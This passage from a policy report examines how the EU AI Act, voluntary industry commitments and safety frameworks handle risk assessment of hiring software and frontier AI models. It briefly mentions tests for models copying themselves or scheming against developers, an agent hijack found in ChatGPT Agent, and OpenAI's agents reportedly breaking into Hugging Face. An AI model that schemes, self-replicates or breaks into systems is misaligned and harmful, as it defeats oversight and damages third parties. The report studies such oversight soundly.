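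The second procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do the check. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system afterwards. It can also run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need this procedure. Providers of these systems can choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If those standards don't exist and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, the provider has to use a notified body.

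### After the sale

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. For software that keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A change in who applies, such as the one that lowered the women's selection rate, doesn't count either, because nobody has modified the software.

Providers and employers have to catch such changes through monitoring instead. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its product performs, and employers must watch how it works and report problems. The provider must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It has to do so as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The omnibus replaced a planned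 compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance published by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. They can demand the documentation and training data, order changes and take a product off the market. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, and the omnibus gave slightly larger firms the same limit. A small software company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000, while a company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million.

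The European Commission's AI Office will supervise some hiring tools itself. The omnibus gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for systems built into very large online platforms. LinkedIn is one of those platforms, so its AI recruiting tools would come under the AI Office. The office can inspect premises, seal records, order a company to explain its system, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to cooperate.

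Much existing software may never have to go through the compulsory assessment. Products already on the market when the high-risk rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Under the omnibus, a product counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A company that sells one copy on 1 December 2027, before the rules start, can therefore keep selling the same version without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

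Companies that frequently update their products won't be able to use this exemption for long. But the exemption gives them a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that would make the software fairer.

### Which users have to assess the effect on rights?

The checks so far are mostly about the product, which the provider knows best. The provider may not know who will apply for a particular job or what happens to people the software rejects. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain:

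- a description of the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty to carry out an assessment covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so most private employers are not covered. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private organisations may provide public services. A city council that buys the screening software has to assess its effect on applicants, and a private hospital probably does too. A supermarket chain that buys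 the same software doesn't have to, even if it rejects many more people.

The council might find that applicants who have taken career breaks to care for children are at risk. It would then have to explain how staff will review their applications and where these applicants can complain. Article 27 sets no maximum level of risk, so the council could meet this duty by describing a serious risk and how it plans to deal with it. The council can reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, but has to update it if the facts change.

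The council sends its results to the national market surveillance authority on a form that the AI Office will design. The omnibus also lets the council copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law often requires. This saves work, though it could encourage organisations to treat discrimination as a privacy issue. Public authorities have to put a summary of their findings in the EU database, but private organisations don't.

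Article 27 is also not among the duties covered by the €15 million or 3% ceiling on fines. Member states must set penalties for every breach of the Act, so what happens to an organisation that skips the assessment will depend mostly on national law.

### What a frontier developer has to do

Annex III lists uses, so general-purpose models aren't on it. The Act has a separate chapter for these models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a provider can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

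Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has four duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. These duties already apply to models released since August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make earlier models comply.

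The detail on which tests to run is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in the law itself. Independent experts drafted the code with companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer to examine at least four dangers: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

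A developer that signs the Code sets out in advance, in a written framework, how much risk it will accept. It tests each model and goes ahead only if the risk is within those limits. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

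The Code also specifies who is responsible inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part and provides a checklist. A developer has to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The aim is to prevent the team that wants to release a model from being the only one that can say whether it is dangerous.

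Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in Article 55 either way. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that refuses to sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. However, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied. Only following harmonised standards does that. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Commission hasn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

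The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers weren't on the list either. Developers that didn't sign still had to comply with Article 55 if they offered a model with systemic risk in the EU.

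The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office has strong powers, but it uses them after the developer has made its decision. The developer still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, and if a report arrives on the day of release, officials have no time to object beforehand. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far Article 55 covers models that developers use only internally, although signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life.

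### Is self-assessment good enough?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's first draft for letting providers of nearly all listed systems check their own compliance. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, made a similar complaint about the final Act in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024). She also objected to the Act's exemptions and weak oversight.

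The ban on exempting systems that profile people closes the most obvious loophole for the screening software. Self-assessment is the bigger problem, because the company chooses the test data and the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the software passes. Even an honest company may overlook a problem, because the people checking the software also built it.

The main argument for self-assessment is that there are too few qualified outsiders. If the law required a notified body for every listed use before enough of them existed, companies would have to wait, and the bodies might rush their work. The omnibus supports this argument because it describes the national arrangements for conformity assessment as late. It also lets notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices temporarily assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act.

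A shortage of assessors is a good reason to introduce outside checks slowly, but not to rely on self-assessment permanently. The Act lets the Commission extend outside checks to hiring and the other listed uses without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But the Commission will have little evidence on self-assessment for some time, because hiring software won't have to undergo it until December 2027.

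The other argument is that an authority can reopen any company's assessment. The company has to keep its documentation for ten years, so a dishonest declaration could be discovered long after the sale. This should deter a company that expects an inspection. Suppose the small company with a turnover of €10 million could save €50,000 by not testing its software properly. Since its maximum fine is €300,000, skipping the tests would save it money on average unless the chance of being caught and fined the full amount is at least one in six. The risk of being ordered to withdraw the product, which could cost the company much more, also makes cheating less attractive, but only if authorities carry out inspections.

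National authorities would need many more staff to inspect one product in six, and the omnibus gives countries' slowness in setting up these authorities as one reason for the delay. The authorities will probably rely largely on complaints and incident reports. Applicants will be better able to complain than they are now, because employers that use a high-risk system will have to tell them so. But applicants still won't be able to see how the system scored everyone else.

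### Who decides what the requirements mean?

Veale and Borgesius thought the real rules would come from CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write European standards. For example, the Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and a standard would explain how to measure that. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. Veale and Borgesius objected that these organisations have little experience with fundamental rights, that consumer and civil rights groups struggle to take part, and that the European Parliament can't veto a standard.

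Defenders can point out that the standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove that its own approach is just as good, which few small companies are likely to try. Defenders can also point out that the Commission decides what to request and whether to give the result legal effect, and that it can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. Engineers are better placed than legislators to say how to test software for accuracy, but how much worse a product may treat women than men is a political question.

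The bigger problem is that most of the standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A quality management standard can help a company organise its tests and records, but it won't define what counts as a biased result.

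If the remaining standards aren't ready by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to have a notified body assess their systems, unless the Commission has issued specifications. The hiring company will still assess itself, but without a standard to follow.

### What can outsiders see?

Unlike Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, the AI Act doesn't require providers to publish a justification of their systems. The public database will describe each system and its purpose, and include the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The technical documentation, which contains the test results, goes only to the authorities, so a researcher who suspects that a system is biased can't check the evidence behind the company's declaration.

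Some people and bodies can get more information. If the software contributed to an applicant's rejection, the applicant can ask the employer to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. Publishing a full technical file could reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the scores. Publishing selection rates for men and women would carry very little of either risk, so these concerns are a weak reason to keep the rates confidential.

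Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". For hiring software, she is right that little has changed except the date. Small companies get simpler paperwork, but they still have to manage risks, check their data, document their tests and monitor the results. Companies complained about these duties, but nearly all of the duties will still apply from December 2027.

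## Do companies carry out voluntary assessments?

Outside the EU, frontier developers that assess a model before release usually do so because they promised to, not because a law requires it, although some US states have begun to legislate. The largest developers keep most of these promises in some form, but they have published some results late, rushed some tests and rewritten some promises.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined how often governments rely on non-binding provisions. They chose jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and so have to govern models built elsewhere, which meant including the EU but not the United States or China. They recorded provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents.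 Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and bills.

A count like this gives a short guideline the same weight as Article 55 of the AI Act, so the 22% is a rough guide at best. It is more telling that Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for a model developer to evaluate its model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It obliges developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks, but Schwab and colleagues treat risk assessment separately from evaluation and verification. Several governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none has the power to act on what it finds.

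### What companies have agreed to do

The White House obtained the first major set of voluntary commitments in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments. The first is to have staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and harm to society. Companies also promised to report publicly on each model's abilities, limits and safety tests, to share information about risks with governments and competitors, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

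The White House's voluntary commitments covered only some releases. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 agreed to apply them to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the eight that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company slightly behind its rivals could release a much better model than its last one without having to report on it.

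In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each company agreed to assess severe risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul commitments are stricter than those of 2023 because they link test results to the release decision, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

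None of this applies to the company selling the screening software, which doesn't train frontier models. It could use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for organisations of any kind. To carry out the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), the company would make someone responsible for risk, write down who will use the software and whom it might harm, test it, and deal with what it found, including deciding whether to sell the product at all. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so the company could find that its software selects two-thirds as many women as men, accept this, and still be following the framework.

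HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024, puts more emphasis on the people affected. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and isn't part of the EU. An organisation using HUDERIA first analyses the AI system's context to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. It then consults the people the system may affect, assesses how serious and likely the harms are, and writes a plan to reduce them. Seriousness depends partly on how many people a harm would affect and whether anyone could undo it. An applicant whom hiring software rejects for one job can apply elsewhere, but if hundreds of employers use the same software, it may reject her everywhere. An assessor who looked at one employer at a time would miss this. States that join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI have to provide for risk assessment, but they don't have to use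 HUDERIA.

| Regime | Which of the two example products it suits | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Frontier model | The public, as far as the company publishes them |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier model | The public sees the framework, and governments may see more |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Both, but especially the screening software | The organisation itself |
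| HUDERIA, 2024 | Screening software | The organisation, and the people it consults |
| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | Frontier model | The institute and the developer |
| US federal testing framework, 2026 | Frontier model with advanced hacking skills | The government and the developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Frontier model | The company's board and its auditor |

### Testing by agreement with governments

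The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), like its British counterpart, tests models by agreement. In May 2026 it announced that it would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI also said its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were continuing on renegotiated terms. Meta was not among the companies named, and in late June the White House was still urging it to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

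An executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a more formal arrangement. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then:

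- ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

"Up to" makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for only two days would still be within the terms of the order. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the results.

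Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Only companies that take part receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. In Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. It is harder to see why the government can't reveal how long its tests last or what it expects from a company whose model does badly. Until it does, nobody outside the process can tell whether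 a participating company has kept its side of the agreement.

The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by putting them under export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available. Other developers deciding whether to let officials test their models would have had that example in mind.

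### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. The commitments don't specify how a company should fulfil them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using its own words. For example, they split the red-teaming commitment into whether the company had tested internally, whether it had used outsiders, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. They then searched the material each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if its own documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise.

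The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most of them were achievable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. This may be because they took the promises more seriously, but they are also mostly large companies that build frontier models and publish a lot about them. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off date.

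Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still guard their models, because a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. If all 11 had met all three indicators for weight security without disclosing it, the true average would be about 85%. The promise also made little sense for some signatories, which mostly didn't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

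Scoring companies on public evidence can also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies had said about themselves and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treats companies alike, but a company gets a point for a test it describes convincingly but carried out badly. It also gets the same point for a month of red-teaming as for an afternoon, because the indicators are scored yes or no.

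Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, shows what such a score can hide. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses, but the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought most of the companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, though often weakly. He found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments specifically mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a step towards the same ability.

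The same article cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI completed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week before releasing it in May 2024. One whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and that they "basically failed at the process."

We can't determine from either kind of error how far the true figure is from 53%. The scores are better evidence about disclosure than about safety, and they are almost two years old. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and what they would have done anyway. Without the second part, a government can't tell whether it has changed a company's behaviour or only got the company to sign up to its existing policies.

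### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, whether a company has a public safety framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Before Seoul, only a few developers had anything similar.

Two companies that signed at Seoul, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China, still had no full public framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised both to publish one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed, had no full public framework either.

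The index is a broader assessment of nine developers. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas on the American A-to-F scale, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Six of the indicators cover how the company assesses risk, and four cover its safety framework.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
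| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The experts rated OpenAI highest on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used more outside testers. They also liked Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. They were much less impressed by how companies act on the results. At xAI, they found no procedure for taking worrying results into account when deciding whether to release a model. At OpenAI, leaders could overrule the internal safety group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. The experts also told OpenAI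 to assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades measure companies against the experts' views of good practice, whatever the companies had promised. A developer that promised nothing could still get an F, and one that kept every promise could get a C if the promises were weak. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute doesn't publish their individual grades, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

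The institute isn't a neutral observer. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several panel members share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral complained that the institute's method penalises developers that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for the screening software, whose maker could adapt a published model and test the result. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous abilities, because a criminal who downloads the weights won't add controls.

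The institute also sent the companies a survey. The four with the lowest overall scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer. They may have lost marks because they didn't report things they do, or they may have had little to report. The ranking among the top four is more reliable in this respect, since all of them replied.

### Late reports and weaker promises

Developers normally publish their test results in a model card or system card, a document issued with the model that describes its abilities, limits and risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

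OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than those already available, and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's defence was weaker, because calling a model experimental doesn't make it less capable, and the public was already using it. Since the card appeared three weeks late, nobody outside the company could have used it to object to the release or to decide whether to wait, even if the card was accurate and Google had finished the tests on time.

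A developer can also meet a voluntary commitment by weakening it beforehand. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Its framework still required the company to decide before release whether the model needed stricter safeguards than its predecessors had. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a weapon.

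Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts" and advised Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its framework. These changes affect the most important part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to deploy a model that its developer can't make safe enough. A company that drops its promise to pause can still run every test, but it no longer commits to stopping if the results are bad, which was the main consequence of the assessment.

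Some of the same companies have made their frameworks more thorough in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) and internal deployment. Meta's describes in more detail how the company identifies risks. Anthropic's includes a commitment to third-party audits. The frameworks have become longer and more specific about what to test, but less firm about what the company will do after a bad result.

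Tests can also be dangerous if a company rushes them. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns for months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI was carrying out an assessment at the time of the break-in, so it would have earned a point on a scorecard based only on whether developers test their models.

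### Assessments that changed something

Voluntary tests have also led to improvements. Brundage and colleagues give examples of problems that government institutes found and developers fixed before release, and these are the clearest evidence that the agreements can work. Other problems are fixed only after release. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of the report. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found the weaknesses in the released version, so customers were exposed to them for a while.

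The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 case is a stronger example of a government changing a release, because Anthropic improved the models' security before customers got them. But it is poor evidence for voluntary assessment, since the government had used export controls. Forlini's other cases are closer to voluntary assessment. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. It isn't public whether the tests changed either product.

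Developers sometimes stop without visible outside pressure. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although it had earlier weakened its promise to pause. Sam Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company's promises are therefore an imperfect guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised.

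The timing of the halt suited OpenAI, which was about to sign a new set of promises at the White House. But halting a rollout costs a developer money and gives its rivals time to catch up, so it is better evidence of voluntary assessment than a published policy is.

### New promises with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The six companies agreed to set up controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing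 some of these things or had already promised them.

The accord fills one gap in the 2023 commitments, which involved outsiders in testing models but not in checking the company's own controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps could later become law.

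At first it had no deadlines. The White House published some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

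Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments precise enough to check, and some of the accord's are. By January it should be possible to tell whether each company has hired an auditor, if it names the firm. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen enough to judge the controls. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

In the same week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as principles for a "human-centred approach" to developing and using AI. They are so general that compliance is even harder to judge than it was for the 2023 commitments, whereas it is possible to check whether a company has missed a deadline on 31 December.

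## Why might non-binding assessment fall short?

A developer can keep all its promises about assessment and still release a dangerous model, because it usually wrote the promises, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. Even an honest company may make mistakes at any of these steps, and competition gives it reasons to be less careful than it would like.

### The company sets the test and marks it

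Suppose the company selling the screening software promises to test it for bias and finds that the software selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 67%. If the company can choose its pass mark after seeing this figure, it can choose 60% and pass. Even if it has to choose the pass mark beforehand, it can still choose which past applications to test.

Frontier developers have similar freedom. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. One danger threshold is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Outsiders have little of the information needed to judge this. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that licensing would let citizens decide democratically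 how a technology may be used, but a company that sets its own limit for catastrophic risk makes part of that decision for them.

Developers can reply that nobody else knows where to put the threshold either. When Anthropic (2026) explained a major rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

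Someone has to decide what to do when the results are unclear, and a government agency would have faced the same uncertainty as Anthropic. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, but under a voluntary regime, a company that is short of money can decide that the same results prove nothing.

### What outsiders get to see

In 2024 Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that companies claimed to do comprehensive red-teaming but outsiders didn't know what the companies tested for or found. Companies publish more now, but they still choose what to leave out. Anthropic, for example, can redact its risk reports to protect trade secrets and for other reasons. Its policy requires an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a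 model has crossed the threshold, and either its leaders or the trust that helps oversee the company can decide that a report omits too much. The trust can also require a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

The review may also come too late. The chief executive must approve the report before it goes to the board, and the reviewer can receive it up to a week after the board does. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment.

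The same policy contains some real protections. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they may publish their criticisms. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. A misleading report would therefore succeed only if many well-informed people believed it or stayed silent.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The first evaluators had started by November. This could solve much of the secrecy problem, but because the evaluators are there by invitation, Anthropic could tell them to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

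### Promises can change

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

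In the February 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By July the company had revised the policy four more times. The board has to approve each change, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish it until the day it takes effect.

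A company has most reason to rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may be exactly when the public needs it. Anthropic has a serious argument for rewriting its own promise. If one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Openly changing the promise was also better than keeping it and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which Anthropic points out it could have done.

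Still, every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, so this argument gives all of them a reason to continue. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But it accepts that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a competitor is close.

Legislatures change their rules too, as the EU did when it postponed its requirements for hiring software. But a company can't change a law by itself; it has to persuade people who may disagree with it.

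A company may not need to rewrite its policy to release a model after a bad result. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high, the company can still go ahead by arguing that its own models add relatively little to that risk, provided that the board and the trust approve. A regulator would also weigh benefits against risks and might reach the same conclusion, but the company has a reason to be optimistic about the balance because it gets the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

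### People and companies that a promise doesn't reach

Suppose the software company announces that it will check for bias every year, and then stops. A woman whom the software rejects generally can't sue the company for breaking its promise, because it didn't make that promise to her. She needs another legal claim.

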